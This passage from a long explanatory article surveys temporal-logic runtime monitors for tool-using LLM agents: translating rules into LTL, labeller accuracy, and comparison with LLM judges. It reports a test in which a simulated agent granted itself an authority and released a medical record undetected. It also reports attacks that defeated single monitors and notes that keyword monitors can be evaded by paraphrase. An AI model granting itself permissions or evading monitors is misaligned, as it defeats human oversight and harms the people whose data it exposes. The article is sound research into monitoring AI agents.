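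A catalogue spares the user these details. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published the best-known one in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999). Each entry pairs a plain description with a tested formula, and the user only has to insert the propositions. Four of the patterns cover most of the rules discussed so far:

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
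| Absence | P never happens | □¬P | "Do not drop things" |
| Existence | P happens at some point | ◇P | the agent pays |
| Response | S follows every P | □(P → ◇S) | R2 |
| Precedence | P does not happen before S | (¬P U S) ∨ □¬P | R1 and R3 |

The user also chooses a scope, the part of the run where the pattern applies: the whole run, before an event, after an event, or between two events. The recall rule from the previous section, □(recall → □¬ship), is the absence pattern with the scope "after a recall".

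A rule can still be ambiguous when a catalogue supplies its formula. In the recall formula, "after" includes the step of the recall, so a shipment in that step is a violation. If the ban should begin one step later, the formula has to be □(recall → ○□¬ship). People seldom notice that their wording doesn't specify when the ban begins.

### Translation by a language model

An LLM can be given a rule as written and asked for the formula, but the first attempts were poor. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled had models translate 30 sentences into past-time LTL. GPT-3.5 translated 10% correctly when its prompt explained the operators but gave no examples, and a version fine-tuned on 570 sentence-formula pairs translated 30% correctly.

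Newer models do much better, but the results depend heavily on the test set. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, which gave 450 formulas to review by hand. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas at random, turned each into four English sentences, and asked models to recover the formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised translator and compares it with general models.

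| Study | Test set | Model | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | 112 aerospace requirements | GPT-4o | 44% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 software requirements | GPT 5.2 (best of six) | 83% |
| | | GPT 5-mini (worst of six) | 63% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences with placeholders such as "prop_1" | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 67% |
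| Bayat and colleagues | instructions to a robot | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | sentences about a specific setting | its own translator | 28% |
| | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% |

Part of the spread comes from grounding, which means connecting the words of a sentence to the propositions available in a particular setting. With placeholders, a model only has to get the logic right. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that existing systems handled the logic accurately but struggled with grounding. The drop from 69% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.7 fits this finding.

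Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas gained more parts and deeper nesting, while sentence length had little effect. Their largest formula has 80 symbols and R1 has eight, so their averages probably understate accuracy on ordinary company rules. But even at 83% accuracy per rule, a model translating the 27 rules in the Toronto study's logistics domain would get between four and five wrong on average. If errors were independent, it would have less than a 1% chance of translating every rule correctly.

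Almost none of these errors are syntax errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 94% of the outputs were well formed, but only 28% had the right meaning. The most common error in Newcomb and Ochoa's classification, with 32 cases, was a formula that left out part of the requirement. In 23 cases, the formula could be true on a run that broke the requirement.

One of their 15 requirements allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. The models translated it correctly on only 17% of attempts, and they usually failed because they reversed the implication. If the purchasing company had the rule "The agent may make payments, except during an audit," the same mistake would produce □(¬audit → pay). This formula requires the agent to pay at every step outside an audit and forbids nothing during one. The correct version is □(audit → ¬pay).

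"Unless" is also hard to translate. In one aerospace requirement it meant "until a condition occurs", but GPT-4o translated it as a simple negation. For the rule "Make no payments to this supplier unless the dispute is settled", the "until" reading gives (¬pay U settled) ∨ □¬pay, and the negation reading gives □(¬settled → ¬pay). If "settled" is true only at the step where the parties settle, the second formula forbids every payment after that step.

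### Checking the translation

A person who knows the rule but not the logic can check the formula by having it translated back into English. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical rules, so that □φ becomes "always φ holds", and ask the user to confirm the result. An LLM adds an explanation, but the user confirms only the rule-based sentence. Not relying on the LLM's wording seems justified, because they had to rewrite 29% of the LLM-produced paraphrases in their own benchmark. In *nl2spec* (2023), as summarised by Newcomb and Ochoa, the model instead lists which fragment of the sentence became which part of the formula, and the user can correct a single fragment without redoing the rest.

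The user can also judge sample traces. A program takes two candidate formulas, searches for a trace on which they disagree, and asks the user whether that trace should be allowed. The answer eliminates at least one candidate. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops this idea for LTLf, and its framework can restrict the traces to ones that are feasible in the environment, so that users need not judge impossible runs. Here are three candidates for R3, "No large transfer before a human approves", on three closed logs:

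| Log | ¬large U approve | R3 (weak until) | □(large → approve) | The manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval and no large transfer | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Approval, then the transfer | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Approval, then the transfer, then a second large transfer that nobody approved | accept | accept | reject | reject |

The first two logs eliminate the left and right candidates, leaving R3. The manager never has to look at a formula, so it is practical to ask an LLM for several translations. Newcomb and Ochoa found that, depending on the model, on average 87% to 93% of the requirements had at least one correct formula among five attempts. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because a developer needs to know some temporal logic to pick the right one. Sample traces remove most of that need.

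However, the method can only choose among the candidate formulas it has, and these may all be wrong. For the override requirement, the chance that at least one of five attempts was correct was 33%. The third log in the table shows the same problem with R3. Each of the three candidates gives a different verdict from the manager's on at least one log, and a program that stopped after the first two logs would not have collected the manager's verdict on the third.

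### Tying an approval to its transfer

R3 fails on the third log because it restricts nothing after the first approval. One could require a new approval after each transfer by adding

□(large → ○((¬large U approve) ∨ □¬large))

This formula catches the second transfer, but it raises a false alarm if the manager approves two transfers in advance and the agent then makes both. It also accepts a run in which the manager approves $25,000 for one company and the agent sends $90,000 to another. The proposition "approve" does not record which transfer the manager approved.

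Separate propositions, such as approve₁ and large₁ for transfer 1, would work if the company knew all the transfers in advance. First-order temporal logic removes this condition by letting propositions take arguments. With x standing for any transfer, the rule becomes

∀x: (¬large(x) U approve(x)) ∨ □¬large(x)

The symbol ∀ means "for all". A monitor can treat the formula as a separate copy of R3 for each transfer in the run. After approve(a), large(a), large(b), the copy for a is satisfied and the copy for b is violated. This takes extra memory because the monitor has to keep a record for each transfer that is still relevant.

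Kekatos and colleagues need such variables for a rule on sharing medical records, because authority to release one casualty's record must not count for another's. Their tests also showed that the rule lacked an argument for who issued the authority. The simulated agent had access to the tool that grants authorities, so it granted itself one and released the record, and the monitor reported no violation. They fixed this by recording who issued each authority and ignoring those issued by the agent. R3 has the same gap unless approve(x) becomes approve(x, y), where y is the approver and must not be the agent.

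Clock time needs another extension. Metric operators attach a time window to a temporal operator, so that "Every invoice is paid within 30 days" becomes

□∀x: (invoice(x) → ◇≤30 days pay(x))

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) combines time windows with variables, and monitors for it already run on large recorded logs. Kekatos and colleagues tested a set of temporal rules, one of which requires an aircraft for an urgent casualty to launch within an hour of the report. MonPoly, a monitor for MFOTL, found violations at six points in 18 test runs. DejaVu, used in a version with variables but no clock, found violations at five. It missed a launch that had all the right clearances but came too late.

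### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply first-order temporal logic over finite traces to agents that call tools. Their language builds on DECLARE, a pattern-based language for business processes. The rule's author writes directly about tool calls, so no model has to translate a sentence or label free text. (*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also works with temporal constraints on tool calls, in a system named Agent-C.)

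Each position in an AgentLTL trace records a tool's name, its arguments and its result. A rule can refer to all three and combine ready-made predicates for the order and number of calls with temporal operators and user-defined tests. Variables range over values that occur in the trace. For instance, a rule can require that every file name in the agent's final answer appeared earlier in some tool's output. To check a rule with ∀, the program substitutes each value for the variable and evaluates each resulting formula separately.

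The ready-made predicates have the same problem with R3. Before(approve, transfer) compares only the first approval with the first transfer, so one approval again covers all later transfers. It is also false if either call never happens, so it rejects a run with an approval but no transfer, which the plain until accepts. To apply R3 to each transfer, the rule's author has to use variables or a custom test.

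A program checks the trace against a list of weighted rules and computes a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

The score lies between 0 and 1, and the same trace always gets the same score because no LLM judge is involved. Elkoussy and Perez chose the weights themselves, giving about 73% of the total to rules about the order and number of calls. An average can hide a serious violation. In one of their tasks the weights add up to 46.5, so a trace that breaks only one rule of the highest weight, 4, still scores 0.91. If that rule were R3, an auditor would need the separate verdict on R3, which the program also reports.

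The benchmark has 12 types of procedure, with loops and branches, in which an agent must call simple arithmetic tools in the right order. A program works out the correct run for each task and derives the rules from it. Without enforcement, the seven models had average compliance scores between 0.60 and 0.91, and their most common failures were in the order of calls. Compliance was only loosely related to correctness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a compliance score of 0.74 and reached the right answer in 94% of runs, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 and reached it in 43%.

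Elkoussy and Perez then used the rules as a gate that checks each call before it runs. Rules like R2 can only be checked once the trace is complete. In the milder setting, the gate blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. This raised compliance for five of the seven models and lowered it slightly for the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, rising from 0.60 to 0.87. In the stricter setting, the gate ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule, and three models did worse than with no gate. Part of the compliance gain is automatic, because the gate enforces many of the rules that the score measures. Answer accuracy, a more independent test, rose by only about two percentage points on average in the milder setting.

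The training results are stronger. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on simplified tasks. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the correctness of the answer and a quarter from similarity to the correct run. On two procedures left out of training, accuracy rose from 8% to 46% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13% to 57%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 51 to 9. Because the reward combined three measures, it is unclear how much the compliance score contributed to these gains. The experiment also tested only one small model, which still failed every task that combined nested loops with branches.

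### Rules about place and content

Some policy clauses restrict more than order and time. Kekatos and colleagues split each clause into a spatial part (where things may be), a temporal part (in what order and within what time) and a textual part (the content of documents). Each part has its own monitor, which checks every proposed action, and the strictest of the three verdicts applies. In their main example, an agent organises medical evacuations, and an aircraft with a protective medical marking may not carry ammunition across the front line. To enforce this rule, the system has to check where the aircraft is, keep a record that it received the marking, and read the cargo description, which mentions ammunition only in its free text.

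The argument for a separate spatial monitor concerns containment, the rule that a casualty's record must not be able to reach a forbidden computer network through any chain of open channels. A first-order formula can express a direct channel from a to b, or a path through one or two intermediate points. But any fixed formula can only describe paths up to some fixed length, and the actual path may be longer. The temporal operators do not help, because they range over points in time, not over the channels open at one moment. Kekatos and colleagues therefore conclude, in a proof sketch, that no single MFOTL formula expresses containment correctly for networks of every size.

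This result is limited, as the paper acknowledges. If the number of computers has a known limit, a long formula can cover every possible path and even account for channels that open during the run. Temporal logics with recursion can express containment directly. A company with a dozen data stores could therefore manage without a spatial monitor, and would use one only for convenience.

The tests support the split more directly. With any one of the three monitors alone, seven of nine attacks succeeded, and with the best pair, three did. With all three, and a policy of also refusing suspected violations, no attack succeeded and none of the nine harmless runs triggered a refusal. However, nine attacks is a small sample, and Kekatos and colleagues designed them around their own rules. A further 400 randomly varied scenarios also produced no misses and no false alarms, but they came from the same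 families of attack. The textual monitor is the weakest part because it only looks for words on a fixed list, which an attacker can avoid by paraphrasing. The framework also has no rules about the future, so it cannot express that a casualty must eventually reach a hospital.

### Rates, fairness, tone and the formalism trap

Other rules do not fit a temporal formula at all. "At most 2% of invoices may be late" requires counting, usually across many runs. Alamdari and colleagues use a broad definition of monitored properties that includes numerical measures such as event frequencies, but an LTL formula can only be true or false. "Treat all suppliers alike" compares what happened to one supplier with what would have happened to another, so a single trace cannot show whether the agent followed it. Elkoussy and Perez mention a similar limit for rules that compare several runs. Checking these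 rules requires statistics or controlled comparisons.

Rules about tone fit LTL only in part. In one of the Toronto group's examples, a customer-service agent must greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before anything else. LTL can express the order, but the labeller has to determine whether the greeting was warm.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst and colleagues describe a more general problem, the formalism trap. They argue that a mathematical definition cannot capture the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness, because that meaning depends on procedure and context and remains open to dispute. The formula for R3 also misses part of the rule's purpose, which is to have a responsible person consider each large transfer. It is satisfied even if a manager approves everything without reading it, or if the agent splits $25,000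 into three transfers that each fall below the limit.

The usual reply is that people can at least inspect an explicit criterion. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that audits need explicit, verifiable criteria instead of vague judgements that a system is "fair" or "safe". Anyone who thinks R3 is too weak can point to the three smaller transfers and ask for a rule on daily totals. It's harder to show that anything is missing from an instruction such as "handle transfers responsibly".

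This is a good reason to write formulas down, but the formula still leaves things out, so the original sentence should take precedence when the two conflict. The reply also depends on the people affected being able to understand the formula. The error rates in *Little Tricky Logic* make that doubtful for LTL, and Alamdari and colleagues note that audits rarely involve the people whom a system has harmed. Sample traces would let them take part, because a supplier can judge whether a sequence of events was acceptable without knowing what "until" means in logic.

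## How is an agent's text turned into facts the monitor can use?

The monitor receives only the propositions that the labeller extracts from the agent's text. To check R1, "No shipment before payment", it needs propositions that mark when the agent ships and when it pays, and somebody has to define what counts as each. For example, they must decide whether it counts as payment if the agent pays $2,000 towards a $4,000 invoice, or if the bank declines the payment.

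Alamdari and colleagues define a labeller broadly enough to include classifiers, reward models, unit tests, human feedback and prompted language models. For LLM agents, the main options are ordinary code, a trained classifier and a prompted LLM.

### Code, classifiers and language models

Code works well when the agent acts through tools, because a tool call is structured data, with a tool name, arguments and later a result. ContrAgent, the monitor by Xiao and colleagues, computes all its propositions with code, so the same call in the same situation always gets the same labels. Some tests check whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern or whether the caller has a permission. Others compare a number with a limit. If the agent proposes a $50 refund and the maximum is $42, the program can reject the call before any money moves.

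The code has to test the right part of the record. If "pay" is true whenever the agent calls the payment tool, a declined payment will count as a payment. ContrAgent therefore has separate tests for a call and its result, and it runs the result test only after the tool has replied.

Code can label only what the agent's record contains. For a benchmark of customer-service agents, Xiao and colleagues encoded 37 policy rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that require facts from the company's database. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, their monitor flagged 87% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the misses to records in which the danger lies in the meaning of the text rather than in the procedure. A log may also omit the relevant event. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using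 LLM Agents* that public agent logs rarely record approvals.

A trained classifier can label free text, for instance by whether a greeting was warm. It needs labelled examples for each proposition but takes little compute to run once trained. Most classifiers produce a score, so the company can choose the threshold at which a proposition counts as true. The Toronto group mentions this option but tested only two labellers, a prompted LLM and code that reads the simulator's state.

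A prompted LLM needs no training, and adding a proposition only requires writing a sentence. The Toronto prompt contains a text and a list of propositions, some with examples. The LLM is asked whether the action satisfies each proposition. An action satisfies a proposition that names an item if it uses that item, and a proposition that names an action if it performs that action.

This flexibility requires extra model calls throughout the run, and the LLM may mistake the agent's claims for actions, such as by labelling the message "I have now paid the supplier" as a payment. A program that reads the payment service's reply can't make that mistake. The purchasing company could therefore use code to label "pay", "ship" and "large", and an LLM only for "approve", because managers answer in free text.

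### How much of the run the labeller needs

The last step is enough to evaluate a proposition that describes the action itself, such as paying or dropping something. Interpreting the manager's "Yes, go ahead" also requires the question before it, and other propositions depend on a longer stretch of conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a checker for company policies, points out that real workflows extend over many turns and require explicit confirmation from the user.

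Propositions about the state of the world can depend on the entire run. In IPC-Trucks, whether loading area a1 is free depends on everything the agent has loaded and unloaded so far. An LLM could judge such propositions by reading the full history at every step, but it would then have to track events over time, which is meant to be the monitor's job.

There are two ways around this. A program can keep a small running memory, as ContrAgent does with counters and stored values such as the caller's identity. Alternatively, the rule's author can choose propositions that a single action reveals and leave the memory to the formula. The rule "Load into a1 only when it is free" then becomes

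□(load → ○((¬load U unload) ∨ □¬load))

where "load" and "unload" refer to area a1, which is empty at the start. After each loading of a1, the agent may not load it again until it has unloaded it. The labeller now only has to recognise the two actions.

### How accurate the Toronto labellers were

Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately six models labelled the agents' logs:

| Model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
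|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper concludes that LLMs are "highly effective" labellers. Its results support this in ScienceWorld and, for all but the smallest model, in TextWorld, but not in IPC-Trucks, where every model got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. Agents in ScienceWorld and TextWorld type short commands that nearly contain the label already, so emails and conversations would probably be harder to label.

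Model size made almost no difference in IPC-Trucks, although in TextWorld the smallest model was clearly worse than the rest. If the IPC-Trucks task were merely difficult, the largest models would probably have done better, which suggests that all six models lacked the same information. Four of the 27 rules depend on the state of the truck: whether the target area is free, whether the areas nearer the door are free during loading and during unloading, and whether the truck is at the delivery location. The labelling prompt is about one action, and you can't tell from "load package 1 into area a1" whether a1 is free.

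Mismatched definitions could have the same effect. The study's perfect labels come from the simulator's state, where a delivered package stays delivered, but the model is asked whether the current action delivers the package. A model that followed the prompt exactly would be marked wrong at every step after the delivery.

The study doesn't break the errors down by proposition, so both explanations are conjectures. One could test them by giving the same models a description of the truck's contents and a definition of "delivered". If accuracy rose to the level of the other environments, the problem would be the prompt, and a newer model with the old prompt would not fix it.

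Even the high accuracy figures may overstate how well the labellers work, because most propositions are false at most steps. In a 50-step run with one payment, a labeller that never reports a payment is right about "pay" at 49 steps, an accuracy of 98%. A monitor using it would flag every shipment. More informative figures for each proposition would be the share of true occurrences that the labeller finds and the share of its reports that are correct. The study gives neither for its labellers.

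### From a wrong label to a wrong verdict

The effect of an error depends on the proposition and on whether the labeller missed it or invented it. For R1, before any payment:

| Error | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Misses a payment | false alarm at the next shipment |
| Invents a payment | hides every later violation |
| Misses an unpaid shipment | hides that violation |
| Invents a shipment | false alarm at once |

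The direction of the error follows from the formula once the rule is rewritten so that "not" stands only directly in front of propositions, as in R1, (¬ship U pay) ∨ □¬ship. An extra "pay" label can change R1 from false to true but never the reverse, because "pay" appears without "not". "Ship" appears only with "not", so an extra "ship" label can only change R1 from true to false. A company that mainly fears unapproved transfers can apply this to R3 by telling the labeller to report "approve" only when the manager's consent is clear, and "large" whenever there is doubt.

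Sometimes two rules need opposite labeller settings. In ScienceWorld, one rule requires the agent to look around after entering a room, and another forbids it to look around twice in a row. If the labeller reports a "look around" that didn't happen, the error can hide a violation of the first rule and cause a false alarm on the second.

Small error rates add up over a run. If a labeller gets each step right with probability 0.98 and its errors are independent, it labels a 50-step run without any error with probability

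0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If 0.98 is instead the accuracy for each proposition and each step has five of them, the probability of labelling a 50-step run perfectly falls to 0.98²⁵⁰, or less than 1%. To label 95% of 50-step runs perfectly, a labeller needs to get about 99.9% of steps right.

This calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because many errors don't change the verdict. A false "invoice" has no effect on R1, and neither does any error after the verdict is final. TRAC-R did better than the LLM judges even in IPC-Trucks, where its labels were poor, which suggests that many of the errors there left the verdicts unchanged.

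The labeller's errors are also unlikely to be independent. An LLM that misreads one supplier's confirmation will probably misread the next one from the same supplier. For a given average accuracy, clustered errors leave more runs free of errors, but the labeller may miss the same kind of violation every time.

In basic TRAC, an error becomes irreversible once it turns the residual formula into ⊤ or ⊥. If the labeller falsely reports an approval at 1% of steps and no large transfer comes first, R3 will have been switched off in about 39% of runs by step 50 and in over 99% by step 500. For rules like □¬drop, a false "drop" at any step instead produces a permanent false violation, which also becomes more likely as the run gets longer.

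TRAC-R's reset limits the effect of an invented approval, which no longer covers all later transfers. But the reset can't recover an event that the labeller missed. If the labeller misses an unpaid shipment, the residual formula doesn't change, no verdict follows and there is nothing to reset. A miss matters less for a lasting proposition such as "paid", because a labeller that misses the payment at one step can still report it at the next.

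### Labels that express doubt

So far the labeller has had to answer yes or no, even when the text is unclear. Researchers in runtime verification have developed monitors that accept uncertain or missing observations. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) cites a survey of this work by Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, which covers incomplete, imprecise and out-of-order traces. Depending on the method, the monitor gives a cautious verdict, a verdict that can take values besides true and false, or a probability.

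The simplest change is to allow the label "unknown". Suppose the payment service returns an unclear message at step 2 and the agent ships at step 3. Progression can follow both possibilities, so after step 2 the monitor keeps two residual formulas, R1 if no payment went through and ⊤ if one did. The shipment turns R1 into ⊥ and leaves ⊤ unchanged. Since the two results differ, the verdict is "undecided so far", and a person can check the message at step 2. The number of formulas can double with each unknown label, but many will be equivalent. For R1 there are never more than three different formulas.

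A labeller can also give the probability that each fact is true. Research on reward machines, automata that reward a learning agent for a sequence of events rather than for a single action, covers this most clearly. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) points out that most such methods assume perfect labels, and that a few errors can quickly put the automaton in the wrong state. In its example, an agent that mistakes another mineral for gold goes to the depot too early and fails its task.

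The remedy in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) is to keep a probability for every state of the automaton, called a belief. With bₜ(u) for the probability of state u before step t, and Pₜ(S) for the probability that S is the correct set of labels at that step, the update is

bₜ₊₁(u′) = Σ bₜ(u) · Pₜ(S)

where the sum runs over all pairs of u and S for which the automaton moves from u to u′. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) weights transitions in the same way to compute an expected reward.

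A monitor could use this update with the three states of R1:

| Step | Labeller's output | Undecided | Satisfied | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice, certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | pay, 60% likely | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | ship, 90% likely | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A labeller that had to choose one label would report "pay" at step 2, and TRAC would mark the rule as satisfied. The belief instead shows a 36% chance that the agent shipped before paying, which may be enough reason to check.

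The accuracy of these numbers depends on the labeller's probabilities, and the update treats the uncertainty at each step as independent. This can cause large errors when the labeller reads the history. Suppose an ambiguous message from the manager stays in view for 20 steps, and at each step the labeller gives a 10% chance that "approve" is true. The update treats these as 20 separate chances and calculates a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, that the manager has approved. But all 20 estimates are based on the same message, which the labeller gave only a 10% chance of being an approval.

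### Monitoring what is believed

Herd and colleagues distinguish evidence against a proposition from a lack of evidence. In their logic, Subjective LTL, each proposition has a degree of belief b, a degree of disbelief d and a remaining uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the proposition and s against it, the values are

b = r / (r + s + W),  d = s / (r + s + W),  u = W / (r + s + W)

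where W is usually 2. Three observations that the agent has paid and one that it hasn't give b = 0.50, d = 0.17 and u = 0.33. Without any observations, u is 1. The monitor reports a verdict when belief or disbelief passes a threshold, and it can also require that the uncertainty be low.

"Always" and "eventually" combine the evidence from successive steps with a fusion operator, which the user has to choose. Herd and colleagues tested three operators on artificial traces of 80 steps. In one trace, the belief that a situation was safe stayed high, dropped suddenly and then recovered, as might happen with a brief misclassification. "Always safe" still held after the drop with two of the operators, but the third counted the drop as a violation.

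This tolerance makes sense for a lasting condition that a sensor observes repeatedly, such as an obstacle in the road. It suits R1 much less well, because the agent may book an unpaid shipment at only one step out of 500. Evidence that no shipment took place at the other 499 steps should not outweigh evidence of that booking. The logic also lacks the "until" operator, which Herd and colleagues leave for future work, so it can't express R1 or R3 in the form used here.

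### What has been tried on LLM agents

Few of these ideas seem to have been applied to LLM agents. The work on reward machines concerns reinforcement learning, and Herd and colleagues list testing on real systems as a next step.

Some systems for LLM agents use probabilities, but mostly for purposes other than estimating the chance that the labeller has misread the current step. *ShieldAgent* (2025) uses temporal rules over propositions, and Xiao and colleagues describe it as turning policy documents into probabilistic rule circuits. They also mention ABC, which enforces contracts that an agent must satisfy with some probability, and ProbGuard, which uses a learned model of the agent to estimate the risk that it will later break a rule.

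Two simpler responses to label errors have been tried on LLM agents. One is the reset in TRAC-R, but the Toronto study does not compare auditing results with and without the reset, so its benefit with noisy labels is unknown. The other is to avoid interpretation by computing labels with code, as Xiao and colleagues do. On R-Judge, 97% of the records their monitor flagged were unsafe, but it missed 13% of the unsafe records.

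### What remains of the soundness theorem

The soundness theorem assumes a perfect labeller. With an imperfect one, TRAC's final verdicts are still correct about the sequence of labels, but they may be wrong about what the agent did. *LEANGUARD* (2026) has the same limitation. Its computer-checked proof shows that a program evaluates temporal rules correctly for every possible interpretation of the basic propositions, so the proof holds even if the program that computes "paid" is wrong.

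A weaker guarantee holds if the labeller errs in only one direction. If it detects every payment and never reports a shipment that didn't happen, every "violated" verdict on R1 is correct, because its errors can only make the run look more compliant than it was. If it detects every shipment and never reports a payment that didn't happen, every "satisfied" verdict is correct. These guarantees apply to basic TRAC, which doesn't reset after a false verdict, since a reset would change what the monitor checks next.

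Letting the labeller return "unknown" preserves both halves of the theorem, as long as its definite answers are correct. But the monitor reaches fewer final verdicts, so people have more cases to check. If the labeller returns probabilities instead, the guarantee becomes an estimate.

Even without any of these conditions, the probability of a wrong final verdict is at most the sum of the error probabilities at each step, whether or not the errors are independent. For a 50-step run, this bound is 5% if the error rate is 0.1% per step, but at 2% per step it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

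## Do these monitors find violations that an LLM judge misses?

An auditor with a log and a list of rules could skip the labellers and formulas, give both to a language model, and ask which rules the agent broke. Researchers call this model an LLM judge. It takes the rules as written, and the auditor can ask it about a warm greeting as easily as about a late payment. For rules about order, TRAC is worth the extra work only if it catches violations that the judge misses, or catches them more cheaply. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two directly.

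### The audit experiment

Several LLM agents produced the logs in the three test environments, and each auditing method worked on the same logs:

| Method | What the model receives | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without examples | the log and the rules in plain language | marks each action as compliant or names the rules it breaks |
| Judge with examples | the same, plus one to three examples per rule of obeying or breaking it | the same |
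| Judge with examples and true labels | the same, plus the propositions that are true at each step | the same |
| TRAC-R with an LLM labeller | the agent's actions and a list of propositions | decides which propositions are true, and the monitor computes the verdicts |

A judge can err by misreading an action or by losing track of the order of actions it has read correctly. The third method separates these errors by giving the judge the true labels, so it should make only the second kind.

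The score was F1, which combines precision, the share of reported violations that are real, with recall, the share of real violations that the method reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a log contains 10 violations and a judge reports 12, of which 8 are real, the judge's precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 score is 0.73. Alamdari and colleagues averaged the scores over 40 runs. They counted a violation as real if TRAC-R reported it when given perfect labels.

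TRAC-R with an LLM labeller consistently scored highest, though the paper shows the scores in a chart and doesn't state the size of the gap. According to its results section, even small labelling models outperformed the largest models used as judges, although the abstract says only that they "match or exceed" them. The judges flagged some compliant actions and missed some violations. Giving them the true labels did not reliably raise their scores. Alamdari and colleagues infer that the judges struggle mainly with reasoning about patterns over time, not merely with recognising single facts.

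### Judging traces of random events

One experiment uses artificial traces to study temporal reasoning by itself. Each step is a sentence that mentions an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, for example a deer and a red oval with the number 19. A model can read the facts directly from the sentence, so labelling is trivial. The attributes are random, so the model can't guess what comes next the way it might guess that a payment follows an invoice. The model reads a complete trace and a rule, and answers "valid" or "invalid". Half of the traces are valid, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

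The simple rule is ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), which means that A happens at some point and B happens later. The complex rule is a tree of alternative event sequences. For example, a small tree could require a toucan, later a crane or a pelican, and later a deer. The full tree branches four times, which gives 16 paths of six events each. A trace is valid if it contains all the events of at least one path in order, even if other events occur in between.

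The tests varied three things:

| What varied | Simple rule | Tree rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | smaller models begin to fail at about 10 steps and fall to near 50%; frontier models stay accurate | frontier models get worse with distance; smaller models fall to 50% |
| Number of rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | smaller models get notably worse | frontier models get worse too |
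| Number of entities described in each step | smaller models get worse; frontier models hold up | frontier models get worse too |

"Frontier" here means the most capable models in the study.

The gap between events, the number of rules and the number of entities don't affect a monitor's accuracy. Once A has happened, the residual formula is equivalent to ◇B and stays that way until B happens, whether that takes one step or 1,000. With twenty rules, the monitor rewrites twenty formulas, and entities that no rule mentions have no effect on them.

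Alamdari and colleagues did not run TRAC on these traces, because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. TRAC avoids mistakes only if the auditor also evaluates the residual formula when the trace ends, as with the invoice rule. Otherwise it would return "undecided so far" on every invalid trace.

The tests show a clear pattern, but they don't fully isolate its causes. In the distance test, the trace grows with the gap, so the models may be failing because the text is longer. In the test with several tree rules, the gap between events was about 23 steps for one rule, 117 for five, 91 for ten and 40 for twenty. The gap could therefore explain a drop in accuracy from one rule to five, but not from five to twenty, because the gap shrinks over that range.

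The difficulty of the task also depends on how the invalid traces break the rule. If B is missing, the model only has to search for a word, but if B comes before A, it has to compare positions. The paper doesn't specify how many traces of each kind it used, so the simple rule may have been easier to check than it looks. Each setting used 40 samples across 10 random seeds. If that means 40 traces in total, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

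### Does a more exact wording help?

Judges might also fail because rules in ordinary English are vague. Alamdari and colleagues tested this with seven patterns on traces of 200 steps. Five, including absence and response, came from the literature on specification patterns, and two were trees. Each pattern had an informal wording, a precise wording, and a version that added the LTL formula to the precise wording. In the informal wording of the response pattern, a blue item "should eventually appear" whenever a triangle does. The precise wording added that the blue item may appear at the same step or any later one.

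No version reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns. This makes it less likely that the judges would have done as well as the monitor if they had seen the exact rule.

The exact wording may still have helped with particular patterns. One of the seven is the earlier rule about a square, a fox and a circle. The formula requires the circle to appear, but the informal sentence doesn't clearly require it. A model that reads the sentence in the usual way will accept a trace with a square, no fox and no circle, and that answer counts as wrong.

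### How fair is the comparison?

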